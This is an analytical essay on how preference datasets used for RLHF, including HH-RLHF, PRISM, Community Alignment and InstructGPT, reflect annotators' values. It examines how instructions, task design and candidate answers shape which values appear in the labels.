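| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 43% |
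| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 43% |
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer, not a refusal or a brief acknowledgement | +44 | 72% |
| PRISM | Won't give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 43% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 | 46% |
| Community Alignment | Answers directly with practical suggestions | +36 | 68% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 26% |

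Annotators nearly everywhere reward a direct, relevant answer, so information values appear in the labels as well as the conversation topics, at least in the sense that people like getting the information they asked for. Few comparisons offer a choice between information and justice, so this doesn't mean that annotators would choose information over justice.

Annotators in most datasets also favor structured formatting, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment annotators prefer paragraphs to lists.

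The strongest preference on LMArena is against refusals. In the clearest cases, voters overwhelmingly pick a response that complies with a toxic request over one that rightly refuses it. Voters also disfavour responses that avoid sexual descriptions, by 14 points, and this effect remained when the researchers removed every pair containing an explicit refusal. Annotators for PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built for safety training, have an equally strong preference in the opposite direction. Fulfilling a harmful request lowers a response's win rate by 34 points. Developers often combine preference datasets, and a reward model trained on these two would receive contradictory signals about harmful requests.

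HH-RLHF annotators dislike responses that express uncertainty, but the feature behind this finding also covers responses that deflect or fail to answer the question. The annotators may have wanted a useful answer where one was possible. A model could still learn to avoid admitting doubt, and Movva and colleagues cite earlier evidence that training on HH-RLHF makes models overconfident.

PRISM participants, who held about 30% of their conversations on controversial topics, seem to want balanced answers that don't evade the question. They favour a neutral tone (+9 points) and neutral discussion of religion that stays on topic (+9). They mark down responses that assert definite opinions, but mark down refusals to give any opinion even more. Responses on Israel and Palestine that lack substantive information lose 18 points.

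Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reached a similar result for PRISM with a different method. They analysed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 participants and compared only responses to the same prompt. Each standard deviation of refusal or "as an AI" language lowered a response's rating by 2.14 points on a 100-point scale, while relevance to the prompt raised it by 3.69. Length had the largest effect, at 5.56 points. The features of Movva and colleagues cannot show this effect because their method adjusts for length. The two analyses agree less on formatting, where Chen and colleagues found a modest preference for lists and headings, but the PRISM feature for answers without lists leans slightly positive.

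Before the conversations, PRISM participants also rated how much various qualities of a response mattered to them. Of the seven qualities that Chen and colleagues analysed, reflecting the participant's own values or culture came last, at 54 out of 100. Being helpful scored 90, and being factual and informative scored 89. People may therefore want information from a chatbot more than they want it to reflect their values. But safety scored 80, and a person can care about justice without wanting a chatbot to share their culture.

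Chen and colleagues also tested whether people reward the qualities they call important. People who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that other participants saw as strong on it. The researchers found no clear link on average when they instead measured qualities by features of the text, such as the number of cautionary phrases as a sign of safety. That number was almost unrelated to how safe a response seemed, so an auditor who searches for keywords could miss a preference that people really have.

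### Emotional support and injustice

The features closest to the prosocial and civic values have smaller and less consistent effects:

| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |
| PRISM | Offers generic emotional support instead of practical advice | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Focuses on emotions, empathy and mental well-being | −5 |
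| Community Alignment | Puts well-being, mindfulness and relaxation first | −10 |
| Community Alignment | Leaves out social justice, environmental and AI themes | +5 |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out social and systemic criticism | +12 |

The Reddit data consists of pairs of comments in which one received many more upvotes than the other. Someone who posts there about a personal problem may be hoping for sympathy, while someone who asks a model for travel tips in Community Alignment is not. The difference in empathy's sign between the two datasets may therefore reflect what people were asking for more than how much they value empathy.

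The Reddit and PRISM features also contrast support with practical help, although a good reply can offer both. In Lambert's example of the user panicking about a presentation, the warmer reply acknowledges the stress and suggests a practice run. Testing whether annotators reward the sympathy itself would require comparisons in which both replies give the same advice but only one is sympathetic.

Most of the evidence on injustice and equity comes from Community Alignment. Its annotators slightly favour responses that leave out social justice, but the same feature covers environmental and AI themes, so it doesn't measure their reaction to social justice alone. The effect is also small, at 5 points, and responses that raise these themes still win about 47% of the time. Annotators favour direct, practical suggestions much more strongly, by 36 points, and the full description of that feature includes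 not reframing the request as an ethical, philosophical or systemic critique. Most of the penalty may therefore fall on responses that discuss society when the user wanted something else, rather than on concern for justice itself.

None of the features that Movva and colleagues describe for HH-RLHF, PRISM or LMArena is specifically about injustice. Responses may still differ in this respect, since 32 features may be too few to pick up rare differences. When the researchers allowed 128 features in Community Alignment, the number of distinct ones rose from 24 to 72.

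For a rare value, it is better to name the feature in advance and have a language model mark which response shows more of it. Movva and colleagues did this for a dozen features, including discussion of systemic injustice, using 10,000 random pairs of responses from each dataset. Many of the preferences varied between datasets, and some reversed. Flippant jokes, for instance, made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. They left out any dataset in which a feature appeared in fewer than 5% of pairs, so even this approach needs a larger or more targeted sample when a value is very rare.

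### Why sustainability loses in Community Alignment

Among Community Alignment annotators, emphasising environmental sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 points, which means such responses win only about a third of the time. Read literally, this would suggest that the annotators are hostile or indifferent to the environment.

The examples suggest another explanation, which is that annotators may have rejected responses for raising sustainability when the user hadn't asked about it. One user wants ideas for stylish and elegant outfits for a formal event. The chosen response suggests timeless pieces such as a black tuxedo, while the rejected one says sustainability should come first and recommends renting or buying second-hand. Another user, a beginner, wants help building a website. The chosen response starts with the site's purpose and audience, while the rejected one starts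 with its environmental impact and recommends a host that runs on renewable energy. Someone who cares a great deal about the climate could easily reject both responses that focus on sustainability. The model that wrote the responses had instructions to represent diverse values, which may be why it brought the subject up.

Movva and colleagues add that 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. This is fairly weak evidence, since a centrist need not care much about the environment. They also find that the size of the effect varies significantly with the annotators' politics and country, which suggests that annotators aren't reacting only to off-topic answers. If they were, politics should matter much less.

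Individual annotators differ too. The researchers estimate an average coefficient of −0.28 for sustainability, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across annotators. If the coefficients are normally distributed, about 10% of annotators favour responses that emphasise sustainability.

An overall average can also hide a preference that depends on the prompt. Suppose that sustainability is irrelevant to 95% of the prompts and costs a response 38 points there, but is relevant to the other 5% and gains it 40 points. The average is

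$$0.95 \times (-38) + 0.05 \times 40 \approx -34$$

These figures are invented, but they show that the published result is compatible with a strong preference for sustainability on prompts where it is relevant. An auditor could check for this by estimating the effect separately for prompts about energy, transport or the environment.

A reward model also takes the prompt as input, so in principle it could learn to penalize mentions of sustainability in fashion advice and reward them when someone asks how to cut their household's emissions. But it needs enough comparisons of the second kind to learn this. If nearly all its examples resemble the request for an outfit, penalizing every mention of sustainability fits the labels almost as well. Preference training could then make a language model less likely to discuss environmental considerations even when a user asks about them. Movva and colleagues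 warn of this risk but did not observe it. The same could happen with justice or well-being if they appear mostly as digressions in a dataset.

### Principles and reward models as evidence

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) tries to explain the labels with a short list of written principles. A language model reads individual comparisons and proposes rules that would account for each choice, such as preferring the more polite response. The researchers group similar rules, keep one from each group, and test how often each agrees with the labels. The rules that agree most often form a "constitution", which the researchers test by asking a model to follow it and counting how many of the original labels the model reproduces.

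In one experiment, researchers reversed all the labels in a dataset, so that each one favoured the response people had rejected. Without any principles, OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels. When given principles derived from 65 comparisons, it agreed with 66% of the reversed labels on other comparisons. The principles therefore captured some of the preferences in the labels, even when those preferences ran against the model's own tendencies.

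Inverse Constitutional AI is less suited to finding neglected values. By default, it discards any principle that is relevant to less than 10% of the comparisons, so it would probably drop a rule about justice from an analysis of HH-RLHF, where Obi and colleagues put justice at about 3%. Movva and colleagues compared it with their own method on five datasets, taking ten features per dataset from each method. Of the 50 features from their own method, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI. The Inverse Constitutional AI principles tended to be more general, and they missed both the preference for unsafe responses on LMArena and the dislike of sustainability in Community Alignment. But on PKU-SafeRLHF, they did better than the other method's features when both sets were included in the same regression.

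A list of principles also doesn't specify what to do when they conflict. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) applied the same principles first by letting a language model weigh them together and then by taking a majority vote among them. The two methods agreed on only 73% of comparisons, so two constitutions that look alike may lead to different choices.

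*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined what a reward model had learned from HH-RLHF. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo mark every text for 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness and eloquence, and then estimated how much each feature added to the reward model's score. They gave each pair of texts its own baseline to remove the effect of what the two texts share, since they are mostly identical. After training on HH-RLHF, the reward model scored harmless texts 2.09 points higher than harmful ones, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. An earlier version, trained only on other data, had scored harmless texts 0.85 points lower than harmful ones.

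This shows what the reward model rewards, which is not quite the same as what the annotators rewarded. After training, the model still scored the rejected text higher in 26% of the comparisons. Some of these disagreements may come from doubtful labels. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotators only 34% of the time when the reward model disagreed with them both before and after training, compared with 86% when the reward model agreed with them both times. But GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model may share a bias that the annotators lack.

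GPT-4 Turbo gave both responses the same marks for helpfulness and harmlessness in 73% of the comparisons. Its yes-or-no marks would miss differences of degree, but Revel and colleagues also read examples and found that the responses were often hard to tell apart. An annotator who has to choose between two such responses may have no preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes this case from preferences that people form on the spot and from faults in how researchers collect the answers. It proposes removing labels that reflect no preference or giving them less weight. One way to find these labels is to show annotators some of the same pairs twice, because people who had no real preference the first time will often choose differently the second time.

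## How instructions and task design produce the distribution

In HH-RLHF, the same workers wrote the prompts and judged the responses, so Anthropic's instructions could shape both the topics and which responses workers preferred. Other developers took their prompts from customers or existing question sets, which also determined much of the subject matter before anyone compared two answers.

### What Anthropic asked workers to do

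Anthropic gave workers two tasks. In the helpfulness task, as Bai and colleagues describe it, workers asked the model for help or advice, or gave it something to do, and picked the more helpful and honest reply at each turn. They could ask for anything the model could do in text, such as answering a question, editing a document or talking through a decision. In the other task, which Anthropic called red-teaming, workers tried to provoke harmful replies. The instructions for it were headed "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things".

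Both tasks allowed conversations about grief or fairness but didn't encourage them. People who have to come up with a request for a text-based assistant will probably choose something practical.

Bai and colleagues did not try to define helpfulness or harm, and mostly let workers follow their own intuitions. They expected varied data to be about as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked set. But a page of expanded instructions for the helpfulness task did tell workers that a difficult personal situation might call for empathy, whereas someone with a practical request just wants a concise answer. Its two worked examples are both practical requests, one for the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta and the other for help introducing a new dog to a cat.

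Movva and colleagues found that HH-RLHF annotators mark down responses that express uncertainty or deflect. Anthropic told these workers to value humility and never to reward invented facts, but also warned them about replies that fill the conversation with chatter instead of helping. Some of the apparent dislike of uncertainty may come from workers following that warning.

Partway through the project, Anthropic also sent its regular workers ideas for conversations. For the helpfulness task, it suggested rewriting text in another style, asking questions about a long document, and having the model write something paragraph by paragraph. The suggestion closest to a civic value was to have the model turn an angry email full of curse words into a friendly one. For red-teaming, Anthropic suggested tricks such as asking why machine screws are important when cooking pasta. It also encouraged workers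 to treat confident factual errors as harmful, so some red-teaming conversations are about facts rather than crime or prejudice.

### Who wrote the conversations

Anthropic began with US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small paid tasks. Roughly 20 of them produced about 80% of the early data, while Mechanical Turk workers as a whole produced about 80% of the final datasets. Anthropic assessed the most prolific workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, rather than on which replies they chose, and kept working with those who did well. It hired others through the freelancing site Upwork. About 30 select workers regularly received the high-priority tasks, and a larger group worked less regularly, mostly on red-teaming.

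When a few people write most of the prompts, their interests largely determine the subject matter. One way to measure this is the effective number of contributors:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the data that person $i$ wrote. If 20 people wrote 4% each and a large number of others wrote the remaining 20%, the data is about as concentrated as if 31 people had contributed equally. If some of the 20 wrote more than others, the number is lower. By labelling 6,501 items, Obi and colleagues could estimate precisely what these workers wrote about, but a different few dozen people might have written about other things.

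Zhang and colleagues count 115 annotators in HH-RLHF, which is also the number of general workers who answered Anthropic's demographic survey. Twenty-eight select workers also answered the survey, so that count may leave out the people with the most influence on the data. Nineteen of the 28 described themselves as white, and none was 55 or older.

Pay may also have affected the topics. Mechanical Turk workers earned a fixed amount per task, which gave them a reason to keep conversations quick, while Upwork freelancers could earn by the hour. A self-contained question is easier to cover quickly than a family conflict, but Bai and colleagues did not test whether pay had this effect.

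### The balance between the two tasks

Anthropic collected the data in three stages, using better models each time:

| Stage | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons | Red-teaming share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 49% |
| Best of several sampled replies | 52,000 | 2,000 | 4% |
| Models trained with RLHF, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 | 27% |

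Helpfulness comparisons therefore make up about 73% of the data, and information values make up 67.7% of the audit's hand-labelled sample. The closeness of these figures suggests that the helpfulness task produced the information values and red-teaming produced nearly everything else.

That may be roughly right, but the totals can't establish it. Let $h$ be the share of helpfulness items with an information label and $r$ the share of red-teaming items with one. If the sample has the same mix of tasks as the full dataset, then

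$$0.73\,h + 0.27\,r = 0.677$$

If no red-teaming items have an information label, $h$ is about 93%, and if half do, it is about 74%. The equation also holds if both shares are 67.7%, in which case the task made no difference. Obi and colleagues compare chosen responses with rejected ones but do not compare the two tasks. Anthropic collected the tasks as separate datasets, so another auditor could compare them without labelling anything new.

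Even if every red-teaming item had an information label, $h$ would have to be at least 56% to satisfy the equation. Most helpfulness conversations must therefore have been about information.

The overall balance also depends on when collection stopped. Suppose information values really made up 93% of the helpfulness data and none of the red-teaming data. If Anthropic had stopped after the first stage, information values would have made up about 48% of the dataset instead of 68%, even though workers would have talked about the same things within each task.

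### Justice as a reason to refuse

Most of Obi and colleagues' examples of duty, civility and justice begin with a request that the assistant should refuse, such as those about robbing a dentist and buying a slave. They also describe the civility category as moderating requests for racial slurs, antisemitic comments and religious or ethnic fanaticism. In their examples of empathy and well-being, however, users ask for ordinary help.

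A few examples can't show how common such requests are, but other figures support the same explanation. Duty, civility and justice together make up 20.3% of the hand-labelled sample. Red-teaming produced 27% of the data, so it could account for all of them. The classifier also found far less justice in WebGPT Comparisons and Alpaca GPT-4-LLM, which had no red-teaming task, than in HH-RLHF.

If this reading is correct, Anthropic's instructions increased the share of civic values, and HH-RLHF would contain even less about justice without the workers who tried to provoke harmful responses. But red-teaming mostly adds cases in which justice is a reason to refuse. A model can learn from these not to help someone buy a slave, but it gets much less training in helping a tenant challenge an eviction or a committee divide a budget fairly, where the user is seeking justice and a refusal would be a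 poor answer. Obi and colleagues likewise argue that a dataset needs variety within each value, not just more examples of it.

The rule for continuing a conversation narrows the examples further. Red-teaming workers picked the more harmful reply and continued from it. This let them see how far they could push the model, but Bai and colleagues acknowledge it is probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. They recommend that developers who want harmless models have people mostly continue from the better reply. Under Anthropic's rule, the data would contain few conversations in which a user makes a prejudiced remark, receives a thoughtful answer and reconsiders.

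### Prompts from customers and question sets

OpenAI relied much less on invented requests for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that customers wrote 80% of the prompts used to train the reward model (26,584 of 33,207), and contractors wrote the rest. The customers typed theirs into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models.

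Contractors sorted the prompts by use. Generating text, such as a story or an advert, accounted for 45.6%, open-ended questions for 12.4%, brainstorming for 11.2% and chat for 8.4%. Rewriting, summarizing and other uses made up the rest. Although many of these prompts ask for writing rather than facts, the seven-category scheme might still put most of them under information values, because it counts creativity as Wisdom/Knowledge.

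Only 1.1% of the reward model's training prompts, or about 365, were requests for a moral judgment, and 7.7% were requests for opinions. These figures are approximate because not every prompt had a label for every attribute.

OpenAI's own choices also affected the mix. The company used prompts only from the Playground, not from finished products built on its models, because it was easier to get consent there. It limited each customer to about 200 prompts and removed training prompts that contained personally identifiable information. That filter may have excluded some messages about conflicts with particular relatives or coworkers, but Ouyang and colleagues don't report what it removed.

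The labelling rules affected the annotators' apparent values more directly. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. They had to work out what the customer wanted, skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear, and consider truthfulness and possible harm. When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, OpenAI put helpfulness first in the training data. For the final evaluations, it asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the researchers "really care about".

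A contractor following OpenAI's instructions could rank complying with a dangerous request above refusing it during training, then rank the refusal higher during evaluation, without changing their mind. Someone who audited only the training labels might conclude that the contractors cared more about usefulness than about harm, when they were applying OpenAI's rule.

The company had chosen its roughly 40 contractors partly for their sensitivity to harm. The screening test measured how well candidates agreed with researchers about which texts were sensitive and which responses were better, and how well they answered sensitive prompts. Selecting people who agree with the researchers makes the labels more likely to reflect the researchers' views. Ouyang and colleagues accept that they aligned the model to a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to human values in general.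 The screening doesn't seem to have been necessary for consistency, since a second group that never took the test agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened contractors.

OpenAI chose the questions for WebGPT Comparisons, so annotators had no influence on the subject matter. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a collection based on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and a few came from sets such as TriviaQA. People on that forum usually want to understand something rather than find practical information, such as the location of the nearest clinic. This explains why the audit put most of the dataset under Wisdom/Knowledge and very little under Information Seeking. The choice of questions also explains the near absence of justice.

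### What changes when the instruction changes

PRISM comes closest to an experiment on this question, because the same people held conversations under three different instructions. The researchers asked each participant to hold six conversations, two of each type, and participants selected the type before writing their first message. As *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* reports, each type made certain topics more common:

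| Type | What participants could talk about | Topics that became more common |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | "anything" | Popular culture, recipes and cooking, travel recommendations |
| Values guided | "something important to you or that represents your values" | Relationships, job searches, religion and spirituality |
| Controversy guided | Something controversial, or on which people in their community, culture or country would disagree | Gender and LGBTQ+ identity, the Israel–Palestine conflict, abortion |

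The researchers found these topics by converting each opening message into numbers that represent its meaning and automatically grouping similar messages. This produced 22 topics and left 30% of the messages ungrouped. They then estimated how the instruction affected the probability of each topic, adjusting for gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion. Climate change was the only topic with no significant link to the type of conversation.

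Participants' backgrounds mattered too, but less consistently. About 11% of the estimated identity effects were significant at the 1% level, compared with the 1% expected by chance. For example, women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and people born in the United States asked about abortion more than people from any other region. But differences between participants can't explain most of the shift between conversation types, since nearly everyone took part in all three.

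Even the examples in an instruction may affect what people talk about. The values instruction gave work, religion, family and relationships, politics and culture as examples, and the three topics most clearly linked to that instruction were relationships, job searches and religion. If the researchers had mentioned fairness or the treatment of animals instead, they might well have received more conversations about those.

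The unguided conversations are an imperfect baseline because the study's design may have biased them in two opposite directions. Participants first completed a survey that asked them to describe their values and core beliefs, which may have made them more likely to raise such subjects. They also knew they would have four other conversations about values and controversies, so they may have saved serious topics for those and used the unguided ones for lighter topics such as recipes. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign each person to a single instruction.

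The instruction also affected which models people preferred. The open model zephyr-7b ranked highly in conversations about controversies but not in unguided ones, while Anthropic's claude-2 showed the opposite pattern. A developer who collects only unguided conversations could therefore rank a different model first than one who asks for conversations about controversial subjects, even with the same participants.

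### Preferences that people form on the spot

The task may affect how annotators judge answers as well as the choice of topic. Training a reward model normally assumes that annotators already have preferences and that the task records them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this assumption often fails for the value-laden judgments that matter most to alignment.

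According to decades of research on surveys and decisions, people often build a preference from whatever is on their mind when someone asks. In 1964, Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related, which suggests that many had no settled opinion. Later experiments showed that people make different choices about a treatment when they read that it has a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% mortality rate.

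Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If the instructions or the task lead annotators to think about practical usefulness, they may give little weight to compassion or fairness, even if a different question would have led them to give those values more weight.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested how stable people's ratings are, starting with PRISM. They found 683 pairs of very similar exchanges that the same person had rated, and in 136 of these, or 20%, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 cases, the prompt, response and model were all identical. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another.

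The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference and 14 reflected preferences formed on the spot. They report that all the inconsistencies on generic content fell into the first group, while those on value-laden content mostly fell into the second. This pattern partly results from their method, because they used the content to tell the two groups apart. They also selected the 44 cases for their inconsistency, so the cases can't show how often people are inconsistent.

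The larger effects come from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. When two requests were worded differently but meant the same thing, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues report that for 18.6% of prompts, leaving out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether the request was harmful.

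The annotators rated requests rather than choosing between two answers, so the 18.6% figure can't be read as the share of wrong labels in a preference dataset. The measure of inconsistency is also questionable, because it compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as a type of crime, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. Someone who carefully distinguishes mild requests from severe ones on the same theme could therefore look inconsistent.

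The calculation behind the 18.6% is also unclear. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five annotators, drawn either from everyone or from only the more consistent or less consistent half. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, verdicts changed for 17 prompts with the more consistent half and for 11 with the less consistent half, but they don't explain how they got the percentage from these counts. Since both restrictions changed verdicts, some of the changes may be due to chance in drawing small panels.

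Inconsistent labels may still be worth keeping. If someone would choose response A over response B 75% of the time, the standard reward model can treat that as a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues agree when the variation comes from weighing real considerations, but object when there is no preference behind the answer or when it depends on wording that a model shouldn't learn from. They argue that the annotators weren't simply careless, because the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks. They leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent labels would produce a better reward model.

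Showing annotators some items twice is a fairly cheap way to check their consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that this would add 5–10% to the cost. An auditor could then compare how often people reverse their choices on practical and value-laden items. If they often did so on value-laden items, the few labels about justice in a dataset would deserve even less confidence than their small number suggests.

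### Training annotators and rewording the question

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) used a simple video game to test how much a developer's instructions can change the choices that train a model, which the research on framing doesn't show. In the game, a vehicle moves around a grid, losing a point for each step and gaining one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Everyone learned these rules first, so the researchers could change the task while keeping the goal the same. Participants then watched pairs of short paths and chose between them.

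There are at least two reasonable ways to compare the paths. One is to count the points that each path earns. The other is to ask how far each path departs from the best available decisions. A path that collects coins while moving away from the destination may win on the first standard and lose on the second. The researchers tried to move people towards each standard in turn:

| Intervention | People in each group | Shift towards points earned | Shift towards better decisions |
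|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant number beside each path | 39 to 43 | Significant | Significant |
| Teach people the standard | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Teach it in one game and test it in another | 10 | Significant | None |
| Change only the question | 9 | Small but significant | Not significant |

In the last experiment, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The two reworded questions asked which path had better immediate outcomes and which reflected better decision-making. In a version of the game with an element of chance, neither rewording significantly shifted people's answers in the intended direction, but one significantly shifted them towards a standard the researchers had not intended.

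Teaching people a standard had a clearer effect than rewording the question. Anthropic's expanded instructions are more like the teaching, since they explained a standard and illustrated it with good and bad replies. But the comparison is loose, because the game had a known scoring system, most of the groups were small, and nobody was judging text or weighing one moral value against another. These experiments show that instructions can change people's choices while their goal stays the same, but not how much Anthropic's instructions did so.

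Annotators may also change their answers because they know the answers will be used to train a model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people sometimes overrode their own judgments to teach a system the norms they wanted it to learn. An annotator who enjoys a rude joke might still reject it, so a label can record what the annotator thinks a model should do instead of what they like.

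### Whether people would ask these questions anyway

The instructions may have had little to do with the skew toward information. Perhaps people mostly want information and practical help from an assistant, and would have asked for it whatever Anthropic told them.

The InstructGPT data supports this explanation. Customers wrote most of those prompts for their own purposes, and hardly any were requests for a moral judgment. PRISM participants also tended to discuss recipes and travel when they could talk about anything, and those who already used language models did so most often for research overviews. If Anthropic had recorded ordinary use instead of hiring people to invent conversations, information values would probably still have dominated its data.

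But neither group is a good sample of the public. Playground users were trying out OpenAI's models in 2021 and early 2022, many of them with a product in mind, and the PRISM participants had separate conversations for serious subjects. What people ask also depends on what they think a model can do. Someone who doubts that a chatbot can say anything useful about a divorce will not bring it up, even if they want help.

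Ordinary demand also doesn't explain the rest of the HH-RLHF distribution. Few people would ask an assistant how to buy a slave unless they were being paid to provoke it. The number of red-teaming conversations depended on Anthropic's schedule, and their content depended on its instruction to elicit harm. Demand may explain why information values have the largest share, but the small share of civic values in HH-RLHF probably results more from task design.

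PRISM gives another reason not to treat the skew as a measure of what people care about. Participants who asked about recipes in one conversation discussed religion or abortion in another when researchers invited them to. They rarely talked about their values when they were told they could ask for help with "anything".

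## How the candidate answers limit what can be compared

Instructions led PRISM participants to raise religion and abortion, but language models wrote the answers they judged. When both answers treat a value alike, as the two secular replies to the grieving user did, a label cannot show what anyone thinks of that value, however well the developer chose the prompt.

### Why the answers have to differ

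Suppose that a reward model scores a response by adding up weighted features. Let $f_k(x,y)$ measure how strongly response $y$ expresses value $k$, and let $w_k$ be the weight that training has to find:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k f_k(x,y)$$

Training on one comparison adjusts $w_k$ according to the slope of the loss:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = -(1-p)\,\big[f_k(x,y_c) - f_k(x,y_r)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the annotator's choice. If the two responses express the value equally, the bracket is zero and the weight does not change, whichever response the annotator picks. Real reward models are more complicated than a weighted sum, so training on other features might still change how they score the value. That change would be a side effect, not evidence of what annotators want.

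Annotators can't show whether they favor a value when both responses support it or both ignore it. If a tenant asks how to challenge an eviction and both replies explain the tenant's rights, annotators can show which explanation they find clearer, but not whether they prefer such a reply to one that advises the tenant to leave quietly.

The number of comparisons that can teach a model about a value on the prompts that raise it is therefore a product:

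$$\text{comparisons} \times \text{share of prompts that raise the value} \times \text{share of those pairs that differ on it}$$

Suppose 3% of 100,000 comparisons concern justice, and the responses differ on justice in a tenth of those. Only 300 comparisons are then useful for learning preferences about justice. Doubling the share of justice prompts would give 600, while making the responses differ on justice in half of the original 3,000 would give 1,500.

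### Two dimensions of human values

To measure how much models' answers vary, Zhang and colleagues needed values on which people are known to disagree. They used two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, which began in the 1980s.

- **Traditional versus secular-rational values.** Traditional values stress religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride. Secular-rational values put reason and individual choice first and are more open to social change.
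- **Survival versus self-expression values.** Survival values stress economic and physical security and go with low trust and tolerance. Self-expression values include individual autonomy, environmental protection, gender equality, acceptance of foreigners and LGBTQ+ people, and a say in political and economic decisions.

A country's position depends on ten indicators listed in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026): happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, the justifiability of homosexuality and of abortion, national pride, and indices of post-materialism and autonomy.

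The dimensions cover some of what Obi and colleagues counted as justice, since self-expression includes gender equality. But fair trials, the distribution of wealth and the treatment of animals don't clearly fit either dimension. Most of well-being is missing too. The happiness question measures how happy people are, not how much they care about anyone's well-being, and neither dimension deals directly with compassion or mental health. Combining several values in one dimension also hides some differences. A person who cares about both job security and gay rights might score in the middle, alongside someone who cares about neither.

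Zhang and colleagues accept that the dimensions are incomplete, but they argue that a preference dataset that cannot capture even differences this broad would be seriously flawed.

### What people chose

The researchers first ran a pilot with about 200 people in each of five countries, who judged sample replies and wrote some of their own. Their preferences varied most on the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions.

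For the main survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matched to the population on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for a dinner idea or a summary of *The Great Gatsby*, and chose one of four replies. One was the default reply from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The same model wrote the other three with instructions to vary a particular value, and the researchers selected and labelled those three by hand. About 70% of the prompts used one of the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, and the rest concerned gender roles or individualism.

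When a user wants ideas for redecorating a living room, for instance, the survival reply recommends durable, easy-to-clean furniture. The self-expression reply asks about the user's tastes and proposes a room that reflects their personality. A balanced reply combines the two.

Choosing a traditional or survival reply scored 0, a balanced reply 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expression reply 1. A person's position on each dimension was the average of their scores on it. Positions varied widely within every country, with the largest concentration near the middle, but the five countries looked much alike. This is surprising because Inglehart and Welzel used these dimensions to tell countries apart. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people from different countries disagree less about everyday requests than about God or abortion.

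### What the models wrote

The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 models and used GPT-4o to judge whether each reply leaned further towards one pole than the balanced reply did. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. They mostly did so in French, Italian and Portuguese too, but some moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. For example, when prompted to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, one small Llama model mentioned civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but free access, accuracy and saving time in Hindi.

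The English replies matched the preference scores of 41% of people. To calculate this, the researchers took the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The figure is therefore not the share of individual choices that models would get right, and it doesn't mean the other 59% would dislike the models' answers. It also depends on the most extreme models, so adding a single model with more traditional values could raise it considerably.

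The figure leaves out every choice of Llama's default reply, which people picked 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so people had two replies of that kind to choose from. But this also removes many cases in which people were content with what a model normally writes. Including them moves people's scores towards self-expression, although many remain on the survival side.

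People may also have chosen the default for reasons unrelated to these values. When someone asks how to change a flat tyre, the default is the only reply that mentions loosening the nuts and raising the car with a jack. The survival reply promises a guide but gives no steps, and the self-expression reply calls the job potentially "meditative", so anyone who wanted to change a tyre would pick the default.

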